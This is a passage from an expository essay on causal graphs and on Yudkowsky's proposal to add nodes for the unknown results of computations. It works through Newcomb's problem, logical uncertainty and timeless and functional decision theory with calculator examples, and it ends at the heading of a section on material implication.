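# Logical Nodes in Causal Graphs and the Problem of Cycles

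## Causal graphs, interventions and uncertainty about mathematics

A causal graph is a diagram of how things affect one another. Its nodes are variables, such as whether it is raining or which number a screen shows, and an arrow runs from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use these graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system, which they cannot determine from correlations alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the field began with the American biologist Sewall Wright and the statistics of the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to shape its present form.

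Each node in an ordinary causal graph is a physical node, meaning that it stands for some state of the world. In a 2009 forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed adding nodes that stand for mathematical facts, such as the result of a multiplication that nobody has carried out yet. The proposal grew out of puzzles about rational choice. It raises questions that do not normally arise in causal modelling, such as what an arrow out of a mathematical node could mean, and whether a path of arrows could lead back into one.

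### Structural equations

The arrows show which variables depend on which. A structural equation adds how. Each variable x_i in the graph has one:

x_i = f_i(parents of x_i, u_i)

The parents of x_i are the variables with an arrow into it. The error term, u_i, covers everything unknown that affects x_i and does not appear in the graph. Despite its name, an error term need not be noise or a mistake. It may be a definite background condition that nobody measured. The function f_i is deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from the error terms.

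The equals sign in a structural equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. In algebra, y = x + b and x = y − b are equivalent, but as structural equations the first means that x determines y, and the second that y determines x.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a gas grill, leaving error terms aside:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
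- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

If the gas is connected (1), the knob is set to high (3), the igniter is pressed (1) and the meat is on (1), the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. The arrow from gas level to flame means that, with all the other variables held fixed at some setting (one with the igniter pressed, for example), changing the gas level by hand changes the flame. There is no setting at which changing the meat changes the flame, so no arrow runs from meat to flame. This test assumes that someone could change one variable while the others stay fixed, which is much easier to accept for a gas knob than for the product of two numbers.

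The grill's graph is also acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. The variables in an acyclic graph can be ordered with parents before their children, so anyone who has the error terms can compute the variables in that order and get exactly one solution. If a graph has a cycle, the error terms may not determine exactly one solution.

### The Markov condition and the two envelopes

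The error terms must also be independent of one another. This is the Markov condition, and one of Yudkowsky's examples shows what goes wrong without it.

Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper and seals each in an envelope. One envelope goes to Outer Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a confederate rolls another die, opens the envelope and adds the two numbers. The confederates roll so close together in time that light could not travel between them in the interval, so nothing that happens at one place can affect the other.

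A modeller who thinks about the two places separately might draw an arrow from the Mongolian die, M, to the Mongolian sum, S_M, and another from the Neptunian die, N, to the Neptunian sum, S_N. Each half looks fine by itself. If the Mongolian die shows 5, for example, the sum is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 11. But the two halves are disconnected, which wrongly implies that the sums are independent. A 10 in Mongolia and a 4 on Neptune each have probability 3/36, so the graph implies that both happen with probability 1/144. The true probability is zero, because a 10 in Mongolia requires at least a 4 in the envelope, which makes the sum on Neptune at least 5.

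The modeller left the number in the envelope inside the error terms. It is the error term for S_M, and it is also the error term for S_N, so these two supposedly independent unknowns are one and the same number. The repair is to give that number a node of its own, E, with an arrow to each sum:

S_M = E + M

S_N = E + N

What remains unknown is three separate rolls of three separate dice, and those really are independent. The probability of any full outcome now breaks into a product with one factor per node:

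P(E, M, N, S_M, S_N) = P(E) × P(M) × P(N) × P(S_M | E, M) × P(S_N | E, N)

The general rule, the factorisation that every graph of this kind obeys, has the same shape:

P(x_1, ..., x_n) = the product over all i of P(x_i | parents of x_i)

First, the probability calculus allows any joint distribution to be written as a chain, P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × P(x_3 | x_1, x_2) and so on, with each variable conditional on all those before it. Because this holds for every distribution, it implies nothing about causes. Second, if the order puts parents before children, the modeller can cross out every earlier variable except the parents, because the Markov condition makes the others irrelevant given the parents. The graph can be wrong at this second step, since most distributions do not shorten in this way. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that a distribution always does if it comes from an acyclic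 set of structural equations with independent error terms.

With the envelope in the graph, the probabilities are correct. The 10 and 4 that could not occur together now have joint probability zero. Twelve at both places requires all three dice to show 6, so its probability is 1/216. The disconnected graph gave 1/1,296.

In practice, a correlation that the graph cannot account for is a sign that the graph is missing something. If two coins in distant cities came up with the same thousand heads and tails in the same order, nobody would accept that they just happen to correlate. Pearl uses the Markov condition to judge when a model is complete enough, which means adding variables until whatever is still left out is independent.

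The choice of variables matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against ones that are too coarse. In the envelope example, suppose the graph recorded only whether the number inside was high (4, 5 or 6) or low. Someone who knew the number was high and then learned that the Mongolian sum was 5 could work out that the number was 4, which rules out a sum of 11 or 12 on Neptune. The coarse node therefore leaves some of the correlation between the two sums unexplained.

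The encyclopedia's other warning is closer to the problem of mathematical nodes. If X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, and we define U = X + Y and W = Y + Z, then U and W are correlated although neither causes the other. The arithmetic is the same as for the two dice sums, but here no envelope has travelled, and the correlation comes only from the definitions of U and W. The usual advice is to avoid variables that overlap like this, which is difficult with mathematical facts because so many of them follow from one another.

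### Screening off and d-separation

Once E is in the graph, we can also use the graph to work out when the correlation between the sums will disappear. Suppose a reliable witness reports that the envelopes contain a 4. The sum on Neptune is then equally likely to be any whole number from 5 to 10, and learning the sum in Mongolia doesn't change those probabilities. In standard terminology, E screens off each sum from the other.

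The general test for reading independences off an acyclic graph is d-separation. Pick two variables and trace every path between them, ignoring which way the arrows point. What someone already knows blocks a path in either of two ways:

- The path runs through a known variable where the arrows do not meet head to head.
- The path runs through a variable where two arrows do meet head to head (a collider), and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is known.

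If what is known blocks every path, the two variables are independent given that knowledge.

The path between the two sums, S_M ← E → S_N, has no collider, so learning E blocks it. The path from the Mongolian die to the Neptunian sum, M → S_M ← E → S_N, has a collider at S_M, so the die carries no information about Neptune's sum until someone sees the Mongolian sum. If the Mongolian sum is 10 and the die shows 5, the envelope holds a 5 and Neptune's sum lies between 6 and 11. If the die shows 6 instead, the envelope holds a 4 and the range is 5 to 10. So learning a common effect can make two unrelated causes informative about each other.

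Independences do not always determine the direction of the arrows, though. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are independent once Y is known, so a distribution that fits one also fits the others. To tell them apart, one has to know what would happen if somebody intervened, or have other information, such as which event came first.

### Seeing and doing

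Intervening on a variable means setting it by hand, which Pearl writes as do(X = x). The modeller replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations alone. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into X. For example, if someone pours kerosene on the grill and lights it so that it burns low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at the knob's setting.

The envelopes give a small numerical case of how this differs from observation. Suppose the Mongolian confederate reports a sum of 12. Only a 6 in the envelope and a 6 on the die can produce that, so

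P(E = 6 | S_M = 12) = 1

and the sum on Neptune, which must now be between 7 and 12, averages 9.5.

Now suppose that a prankster makes sure that the Mongolian sum reads 12 whatever the dice say. That is do(S_M = 12). The equation S_M = E + M no longer applies, and the arrows from E and M go with it. A 12 that would have appeared anyway is no evidence about the envelope, so

P(E = 6 | do(S_M = 12)) = 1/6

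and the average on Neptune is still 7. To compute the new distribution, drop the factor P(S_M | E, M) from the product, fix S_M at 12 and keep the rest.

Sometimes an intervention has the same consequences as an observation. If the prankster writes a 6 on both slips before they leave, the two sums shift just as they would if a real roll had come up 6, because the node E has no parents and so there are no arrows to delete. Whether the consequences match therefore depends on where in the graph the intervention happens. This dependence is central to a famous puzzle about choice.

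### Newcomb's problem

A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the chooser to take only the opaque box, and nothing if it expects the chooser to take both. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves, and then the chooser decides. This is Newcomb's problem, and its payoffs are:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
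|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it, calculated using P(outcome | action). Causal decision theory instead uses P(outcome | do(action)), the probability of the outcome if an intervention sets the action.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, the evidential calculation strongly favors taking one box. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

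In the causal graph, the chooser's state of mind on the day before has arrows to the action and to the prediction, and the prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box. Intervening on the action deletes the arrow into it, so the probability p that the box contains the million doesn't depend on what the chooser does. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both and, if the predictor is as accurate as its record suggests, nearly always leaves with $1,000.

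Evidential decision theory also has problems. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer even though it does no harm. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* faults evidential decision theory for advising against smoking in this case, although the theory's defenders have long argued that a sufficiently self-aware agent would not make this mistake. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem.

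A second forum post from 2009, *Decision theory*, compares three candidates for the node that an agent should treat as its choice. The first is the action, which gives causal decision theory, so the agent takes two boxes. The second is the physical circuitry that produces the action. The predictor examined that circuitry, so an agent that imagines it set differently also imagines a different prediction, and takes one box. The third is the output of the abstract computation that the circuitry carries out. This also leads to one box, but it covers cases that the second candidate does not. Suppose two agents who have never met or examined each other run the same computation, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other. Neither agent's circuitry affects the other agent, but the output of their shared computation affects what both of them do.

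### Not knowing what follows from what one knows

The output of a computation is a mathematical fact, and it is not obvious that anyone can be uncertain about such a fact in the sense that a causal graph requires. For example, a person who knows what a prime is has all the information needed to work out whether 2,047 is prime, but most people don't know the answer offhand. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Removing it requires no new observations. In this case it takes only some arithmetic, which shows that 2,047 is 23 × 89 and therefore not prime.

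Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. It gives every logical truth a probability of one and every contradiction a probability of zero. If arithmetic is treated the same way, the false claim that 2,047 is prime must have probability zero. These probabilities would suit a logically omniscient agent, one that knows every consequence of everything it believes, but no person or machine is logically omniscient. Someone who gives the claim a probability of one half is assigning probability to a situation that could not have occurred. Such situations are called "impossible possible worlds" in the literature.

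The probability that the number is prime describes somebody's ignorance, as do the probabilities for the envelopes. Some statisticians would object that the number either is prime or isn't, and that it makes no sense to talk of probability where nothing is random. But the number in the envelope is also fixed long before the Mongolian confederate breaks the seal, and few people mind saying that it has a one in six chance of being a 4. Both kinds of probability also guide choices in the same way. Suppose a person who cannot factor 2,047 can choose between winning a prize if it is prime and winning the same prize if a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Choosing the first bet is sensible, and it amounts to treating the claim that 2,047 is prime as more likely than 1 in 16. A decision theory needs some probability for that claim to compare the bets. How to arrive at one in a principled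 way is a separate, hard problem.

An algorithm is a procedure whose result may depend on its inputs, like "check whether n is prime". A computation, as the term is used here, is an algorithm with its inputs fixed, like "check whether 2,047 is prime", so it has the same answer wherever and whenever anyone carries it out. A node in a graph needs a value, so a logical node, a node for a mathematical fact, can hold the result of a computation but not of an algorithm whose inputs are still open. Confusing the two can lead to paradox, because the same algorithm can return "yes" in one place and "no" in another when its inputs differ.

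Yudkowsky proposed building a causal graph with "nodes corresponding to the unknown outputs of known computations" and making decisions by intervening on the node for one's own computation. He called the result timeless decision theory. His argument for the new nodes, about distant calculators set to the same multiplication, resembles the case for giving the envelope's number a node. He also wrote that the graph has to respect the usual constraints, of which he named only noncircularity. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* does not prove that the graph will satisfy that constraint. In the post, Yudkowsky acknowledges gaps in how to draw the graph when some computations depend on others, or reason about others without running them.

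In the forum discussion that followed, a reader asked what formal structure Yudkowsky had in mind. If it was a causal graph in Pearl's style with additional "logical" arrows, the reader wanted to know why it would always be acyclic.

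## A node for the unknown result of a computation

Yudkowsky's case for logical nodes replaces the two envelopes with two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and the other on Neptune. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, each will multiply 678 by 987 and show the answer on its screen. As with the dice, no signal could travel between them in time to make a difference. Before Tuesday, an inspector checks both calculators transistor by transistor and confirms that they work and contain the right numbers, but she does not do the multiplication. A trustworthy friend then tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She has no idea which, so she gives each a probability of one half.

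She is also sure that the two screens will show the same number, but it is hard to draw a causal graph that represents this belief.

### Two screens that should not be independent

Suppose the graph contains only physical nodes. F is the factory that made both calculators, C_M and C_N are the states the inspector found them in, and O_M and O_N are the numbers that will appear on their screens. The arrows run F → C_M → O_M and F → C_N → O_N.

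The only path between the screens is O_M ← C_M ← F → C_N → O_N. It contains no collider, and the inspector knows both C_M and C_N, so what she knows blocks the path. The graph therefore makes the screens independent:

P(O_M, O_N | C_M, C_N) = P(O_M | C_M, C_N) × P(O_N | C_M, C_N)

Each factor is 0.5 for 669186, so the probability that both screens show 669186 is 0.25, and the probability that both show 669168 is also 0.25. That leaves a probability of 0.5 that two working calculators will show different answers to the same multiplication. A sensible person would assign these three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

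Yudkowsky uses bets to show what the mistake would cost. The inspector might happily pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, and just as happily pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669168. Each ticket is worth $5 to her, and the graph agrees. The trouble starts when a bet depends on both screens:

- A ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. According to the graph this has a 0.25 chance of winning and is worth $25. In fact it cannot win unless a calculator fails, and the inspector would not pay ten cents for it.
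- A ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168. According to the graph it has a 0.75 chance of winning and is worth about $1.58, so she should refuse. In fact one of the two must happen, and the ticket is a free ten cents.

In the dice example, once the envelope's number was in the graph, knowing it screened off each sum from the other. The inspector knows every physical fact about the calculators, but looking at one screen would still tell her what is on the other, because she doesn't know the product of 678 and 987.

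### Adding the product to the graph

The repair is the same as it was for the envelopes. The shared unknown gets a node of its own, O_P, where P stands for "Platonic". Its value is the result of 678 × 987, and it has an arrow to each screen:

F = f_1(u_1)

C_M = f_2(F)

C_N = f_3(F)

O_P = f_4(u_4)

O_M = f_5(O_P, C_M)

O_N = f_6(O_P, C_N)

Only two error terms remain. u_1 represents what nobody knows about the factory, and u_4 represents the inspector's ignorance of the product. These are independent, so the Markov condition holds. The functions f_5 and f_6 copy O_P to the screen if the calculator works and is set to this multiplication. If the inspector had found a dead battery in Mongolia, f_5 would give a blank screen whatever the product was.

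Now the chance that both screens show 669186 is the chance that O_P is 669186, which is 0.5. The chance that they disagree is zero, and both troublesome tickets get the right price.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, gives a general form of the argument, using the example of calculators on Mars and Venus. If neither of two events causes the other, and someone knows the state of all their common ancestors and of none of their common descendants, d-separation requires the events to be independent for that person. The calculators' screens are not independent for someone who has inspected the calculators, so the graph must be missing a common ancestor. The only apparent candidate is the unknown result of the computation. Yudkowsky invites readers to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts.

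The "must" holds only if the modeller wants to keep the Markov condition. A modeller could instead give it up for this pair of screens and record that they are correlated, for instance with a two-headed edge. The argument shows that a graph that follows the usual rules and yields the right bets has to contain something like O_P.

Correlation alone does not establish the direction of the arrows, because the chain O_M → O_P → O_N implies the same independence between the screens given O_P as the fork O_M ← O_P → O_N. An intervention can distinguish them. If someone makes the Mongolian screen read 669168, neither the product nor the screen on Neptune changes, which rules out an arrow from O_M to O_P. Nobody can run the matching experiment on O_P, because nobody can change what 678 × 987 equals. The arrows out of O_P therefore depend on supposing a different product, and some people doubt that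 this supposition makes sense.

Yudkowsky asks for a separate node when the same computation has more than one physical instance that matters to the problem. If the story had only one calculator, the node would be unnecessary, because the inspector's ignorance of the product could stay in the error term for the calculator's screen, just as the number in a single envelope could stay in the error term for a single sum.

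### Calculators that make mistakes

Real calculators sometimes fail, and a model with a logical node has to allow for this. Suppose three calculators work on a problem whose answer is either 17 or 18, each equally likely beforehand. Each calculator has a 10% chance of showing the wrong one, independently of the others. Two show 17 and one shows 18.

If the answer is 17, the chance of those readings is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it is 18, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The probability that the answer is 17 is therefore

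0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9

Each reading of 17 multiplies the odds in favor of 17 by nine, and each reading of 18 divides them by nine. The single reading of 18 cancels one reading of 17, leaving odds of nine to one in favor of 17.

The readings also change what we should expect from calculators that nobody has looked at yet. A fourth calculator will show 17 if the answer is 17 and it works, or if the answer is 18 and it fails, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In a graph with no logical node, that probability would be 0.5, even after a thousand other calculators had shown 17.

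The calculation assumes that the calculators' errors are independent. If all the calculators came from a factory that wired one key wrongly, they would tend to go wrong together, and three readings of 17 would be little better evidence than one. The graph separates such a shared fault, which affects the screens through F and the states of the calculators, from the product, which affects them through O_P. A thorough inspection can rule out the fault but cannot remove uncertainty about the product.

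O_P is what statisticians call a latent node, a variable that nobody observes directly. To work out the product herself, the inspector would need a hand calculator, a pencil and paper, or her own brain. Each of these is another physical process with an arrow from O_P, and each can make mistakes, which is why people do long sums twice. Yudkowsky therefore proposes to make all logical nodes latent. Once someone has learned the value of O_P by whatever means, the remaining uncertainties about the two screens, such as whether stray radiation will hit one of them, are independent again.

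### Cause-like behavior without pushing

Yudkowsky warns against reading the arrows from O_P literally, as if a number reached into the world and lit up a display. He claims that uncertainty about a computation follows the same rules as uncertainty about a common cause: O_P's descendants are correlated, and knowing its value screens them off from one another. He compares O_P with an ordinary node labelled "calculator". Fundamental physics has no calculators, but a graph with a calculator node can still make good predictions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) likewise takes no position on what sort of thing a computation is.

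This is enough for predicting what the screens will show, but O_P still differs from the envelope's number. Someone who has read the number in the envelope can still keep its node, because the die could have landed differently. Someone who could do all arithmetic instantly would have no use for O_P, because she would give the product's actual value probability one and no chance event could have made it different. The logical node belongs in the graph only because the person drawing it cannot calculate everything. The node can still be used for prediction, but its dependence on that person's limits becomes important when a decision theory asks what would happen if the node had a different value.

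### Are the calculators just two copies of one mechanism?

In a forum exchange, a reader familiar with Pearl's methods asked Yudkowsky how logical entailment could act as causal dependence in Pearl's sense. Yudkowsky answered that, as far as he knew, Pearl's account does not include logical uncertainty, and that it needs to for reasons unrelated to decision theory. The reader still wondered what this had to do with logic, since the calculators are duplicates and causal modelling already has a way to handle duplicates.

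The method comes from counterfactual questions. Suppose the meat on the gas grill came out well done, and someone asks whether it would have been rare if the knob had been on low. A modeller can draw the grill's graph twice, once for what happened and once for what would have happened. Turning the knob does not affect whether the gas was connected, so that node must have the same value in both graphs, and the modeller merges the two copies. Any two nodes that provably have the same function and the same inputs can be merged in the same way. The screens in Mongolia and on Neptune appear to meet this condition. Merging them into a single node with a 0.5 chance of reading 669186 gives the right bets without any mention of Platonic numbers.

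Yudkowsky's point about logical uncertainty still stands, although the calculators in the original story are not the best case for it. Merging explains why the screens agree, but not why the inspector is unsure what they will show. She knows every input to the merged node and the function it computes, so by the usual rules its value should have probability one. To get a probability of one half, the modeller has to add an error term for the inspector's ignorance of the product, which is u_4 again.

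Merging also becomes harder if the calculators can fail, because two screens that might show different results cannot be one node. The modeller would have to split each screen's reading into the correct result and a possible error, then merge only the correct results, and the merged node would be the same as O_P.

Calculators may also work in different ways, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. One might do long multiplication, while the other takes 678,000 and subtracts 13 × 678 = 8,814. The two mechanisms have few steps in common, and they agree only because both methods give the right answer. A more extreme example comes from an old story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. His teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and he saw at once that they make 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. Someone who adds the numbers one at a time gets the same answer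 by a different process. To merge these cases, the modeller has to prove mathematically that the two procedures always agree.

So the objection succeeds for exact copies, where it is enough to recognize the same function twice. It also helps show the limits of the calculator argument, which supports using a single node for a computation that several machines carry out. The argument doesn't justify drawing arrows from one mathematical fact to another, which was the reader's larger worry.

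### Where the probabilities could come from

So far, the inspector's probability of one half rests only on her ignorance of the answer. Yudkowsky does not say how to calculate such probabilities, and suggests asking a human mathematician for now. He mentions that he flipped a coin to decide which of the two candidates to list first, so anyone who refuses to give the answer 669186 a probability of one half should consider whether the number listed first has a one half chance of being right.

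A mathematician could do better than one half here. Since 8 × 7 = 56, the product 678 × 987 must end in 6, which rules out 669168. Anyone who notices this becomes certain of the answer without making any new observations. A theory of logical uncertainty has to specify what someone should believe before noticing this, and how their beliefs should change as they think. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that no satisfactory theory of this kind existed yet.

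*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities over time as it learns which sentences have proofs. To judge the probabilities, the paper treats each one as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm meets the paper's standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

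As a result, the probabilities converge over time, and in the limit they are consistent with one another. The algorithm also learns patterns long before it can check every case. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, it learns to assign about a 10% chance to any particular one of them being a 7. It would also learn the rule about last digits, because if the prices kept assigning a non-negligible probability to products with the wrong last digit, a trader who knew the rule could keep taking money from the market forever.

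The guarantees concern the long run, so they do not ensure a sensible probability for a claim about 678 × 987 by any given time, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. A more important limit here is that the algorithm produces only probabilities, not a graph. It does not determine which mathematical facts are parents of which, or what do(O_P = 669168) should mean. Conditional probability cannot easily fill this gap. Once there is a proof that the product is 669186, the probability of 669168 goes to zero, and the criterion does not ensure that probabilities conditional on 669168 would be sensible.

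A decision theory can postpone part of this problem. When an agent intervenes on the node for its own decision, the factor for that node drops out of the product, as P(S_M | E, M) did when the prankster fixed the Mongolian sum. The agent still needs to know what depends on its choice, but it does not need to know beforehand how likely it is to choose each action.

### The decision formulas

Yudkowsky's rule for timeless decision theory, in slightly tidier notation than he uses in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, is to choose the action A that maximizes

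Σ_O U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is how much the agent values each one. The box-arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". To evaluate it, the agent sets the node for its own computation to A, deletes the arrows into that node, and works out the consequences along the remaining arrows. "Rest of universe" covers everything else the agent knows.

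"This computation" means the calculation the agent is currently carrying out, so the formula refers to itself. Deleting the arrows keeps this from causing trouble. Gary Drescher, an AI researcher to whom *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* replies, illustrates the kind of trouble he had in mind with an agent that has seven actions, each worth its own number. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7. Then it considers action 6 and reasons that, since it always picks the best action, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7 if it picked it, even though action 6 is worth 6.

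The agent went wrong by reasoning backwards from its choice to the reasons for it. In the graph, those reasons are upstream of the decision node, and the intervention has deleted the arrows that connect them to it. So the agent can suppose that it picks action 6 and still value that action at 6. The arrows out of the node stay in place, so if another machine runs the same computation, the agent supposes that the other machine's output changes too.

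Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017, is more general. Its agents ask which output of their decision function would have the best results, where the function is a mathematical object that several physical systems may carry out. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an article on a website of technical explanations, writes the rule as

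Q(s) = [ argmax over π of Σ_i U(o_i) × P(Q = π ▷ o_i) ](s)

Q is the agent's whole decision algorithm and s is what the agent observes. π is a policy, a function that assigns an action to every possible observation. The triangle stands for "given this logical fact", so P(Q = π ▷ o_i) is the probability of outcome o_i if the algorithm's output were π. The agent finds the best policy, then looks up the action it assigns to s.

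A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows why the formula uses policies. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the chooser to take only that box after seeing that it is full, so the prediction depends on what the chooser would do in a situation that may never arise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The policy of taking only the second box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty, is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The policy of always taking both is worth $11,000, as in the ordinary problem. An agent using the formula adopts the better policy, and so takes only the second box even when it can see that the box is full.

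If the triangle means an intervention on a logical node in a causal graph, so that P(Q = π ▷ o) is P(o | do(Q = π)), the formula gives timeless decision theory, with policies in place of single actions. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has fully specified what the triangle means in general, so the wider theory has no complete counterpart to this graph.

### Newcomb's problem with a logical node

To show how a predictor could be like a calculator, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Andy who runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy and put the million in the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. An observer could examine every detail of Andy's state at 7 a.m. and still not know what he will do, because she has not run the program. But she would expect the copy and the original to do the same thing.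 If she thinks there is a 60% chance that Andy will take one box, she should assign the same probability to the opaque box containing the million.

In the ordinary version of the problem the predictor is right 99% of the time. Let D be the output of the chooser's decision computation, A the action, R the prediction and B the contents of the opaque box. The graph has arrows D → A and D → R → B, with these equations:

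A = D

R = D, except that an independent error reverses it 1% of the time

B = $1,000,000 if R is "one box", and $0 otherwise

The chooser is a reliable calculator, and the predictor is a calculator with a 1% error rate. Setting the logical node D changes the output of both. If D is "one box", the predictor has filled the opaque box with probability 0.99. If D is "both boxes", the predictor has filled it only by mistake, with probability 0.01. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, as in the evidential calculation.

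Setting only the physical act deletes the arrow from D to A and leaves R and B unchanged. The opaque box is then full with probability p whichever act is set, as in the causal calculation.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the logical node D | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Set only the physical act A | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The first row agrees with evidential decision theory because D has no parents in the graph, so setting it has the same consequences as observing it. The two theories disagree on the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Neither the lesion nor the cancer is downstream of the agent's decision computation, so the agent's chance of cancer, q, is the same whether or not it smokes. The expected value of smoking is (1 − q) × $1,000,000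 + $1,000, and the expected value of refraining is (1 − q) × $1,000,000. Smoking is therefore better by $1,000 for any q. So an agent that intervenes on its logical node takes one box and also smokes, the combination Yudkowsky was looking for.

An arrow runs from the decision to the prediction but not to the lesion, because only the predictor models how the agent decides. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. If she is offered a binding commitment to take one box before the predictor examines anyone, she accepts, because it makes the million much more likely. If she is offered a binding commitment not to smoke, she declines, because it wouldn't change her chance of cancer. So by her own standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters for choice.

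Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast a shared computation with coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. But if they are doing the same sum, anyone who supposes a different answer in Paris should suppose a different answer in Tokyo too.

### Does the graph assume the answer?

The result depends on D having an arrow to the prediction, and someone might suspect that Yudkowsky added the arrow to justify one-boxing. He replies that the calculators require the same kind of node, and nobody has a stake in what they show. Even an observer who never has to choose a box needs D in order to predict correctly that people who take one box usually find the million in it.

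This defends the graph but not the choice of which node to set, since both rows of the table come from the same graph. A causal decision theorist could accept every arrow in it, use it to predict what other people will find in the box, and then intervene on A when her own turn came. Yudkowsky grants that drawing the graph does not commit anyone to timeless decision theory, so he needs a further argument for setting D. He appeals to consistency. Someone who changes A and leaves R alone may be imagining that two faithful runs of the same computation give different results, as if 678 × 987 could be 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

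A causal decision theorist can reply that to intervene on A is to suppose that something from outside overrides the usual mechanism, like the prankster who altered the Mongolian sum. This supposition is coherent, since two calculators can disagree if someone has tampered with one of them. But it is a strange description of an ordinary decision, in which nobody tampers with anything and the action comes from the agent's own reasoning. D therefore seems the better candidate for what an agent controls when it deliberates. Setting D has its own problem, however, because a deterministic agent's computation has only one possible result. Every other value the agent considers for D is as impossible as a different product of 678 and 987.

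### Opponents that are only partly copies

The predictor in this graph makes a random error 1% of the time, which is an easy kind of imperfection to model. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case, a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. In the graph of this dilemma, the agent's algorithm has arrows to both players' actions, and a random variable X has an arrow to the opponent's action.

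If the agent sets the algorithm's output to "cooperate", it expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. If it sets the output to "defect", it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better as long as the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time. An agent that sets only its own physical act gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the opponent's accuracy.

Here the puzzle specifies how the opponent's action depends on the agent's algorithm. Real predictors may use rules of thumb, or a simplified model of the agent that leaves out most of its reasoning. For such cases, Yudkowsky suggests drawing an arrow from the agent's logical node to a physical node for the prediction, with a suitable error rate. He argues for that direction because a change to the agent's computation would change the prediction, while a change to the prediction would not change the agent. He admits that the suggestion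 is somewhat ad hoc.

Soares and Fallenstein have a more basic worry about how anyone would find the right graph. An agent that looks at the world in enough detail sees molecules rather than algorithms. It would have to recognize its own algorithm in another machine, perhaps in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It would also have to handle algorithms that never refer to its own but tend to give similar results. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for this. Arbital also questions whether the rules for causal models can capture any logical connection more complicated than one algorithm running in two places. That question does not arise in the calculator graph, because O_P is its only mathematical fact.

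## Why material implication and equivalence do not work as arrows

In the calculator graph, every arrow out of O_P leads to a screen. Other problems need more than one logical node. For example, if two agents run different programs whose outputs are mathematically related, each output gets a logical node, and the modeller has to decide whether to draw an arrow between the two nodes and what it would mean.

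A simple way to read an arrow between logical nodes is as material implication, written A ⇒ B, which is the "if A then B" of truth tables. It is false only when A is true and B is false. If arrows meant this, we would not need to explain how one number could cause another.

### A loop of implications

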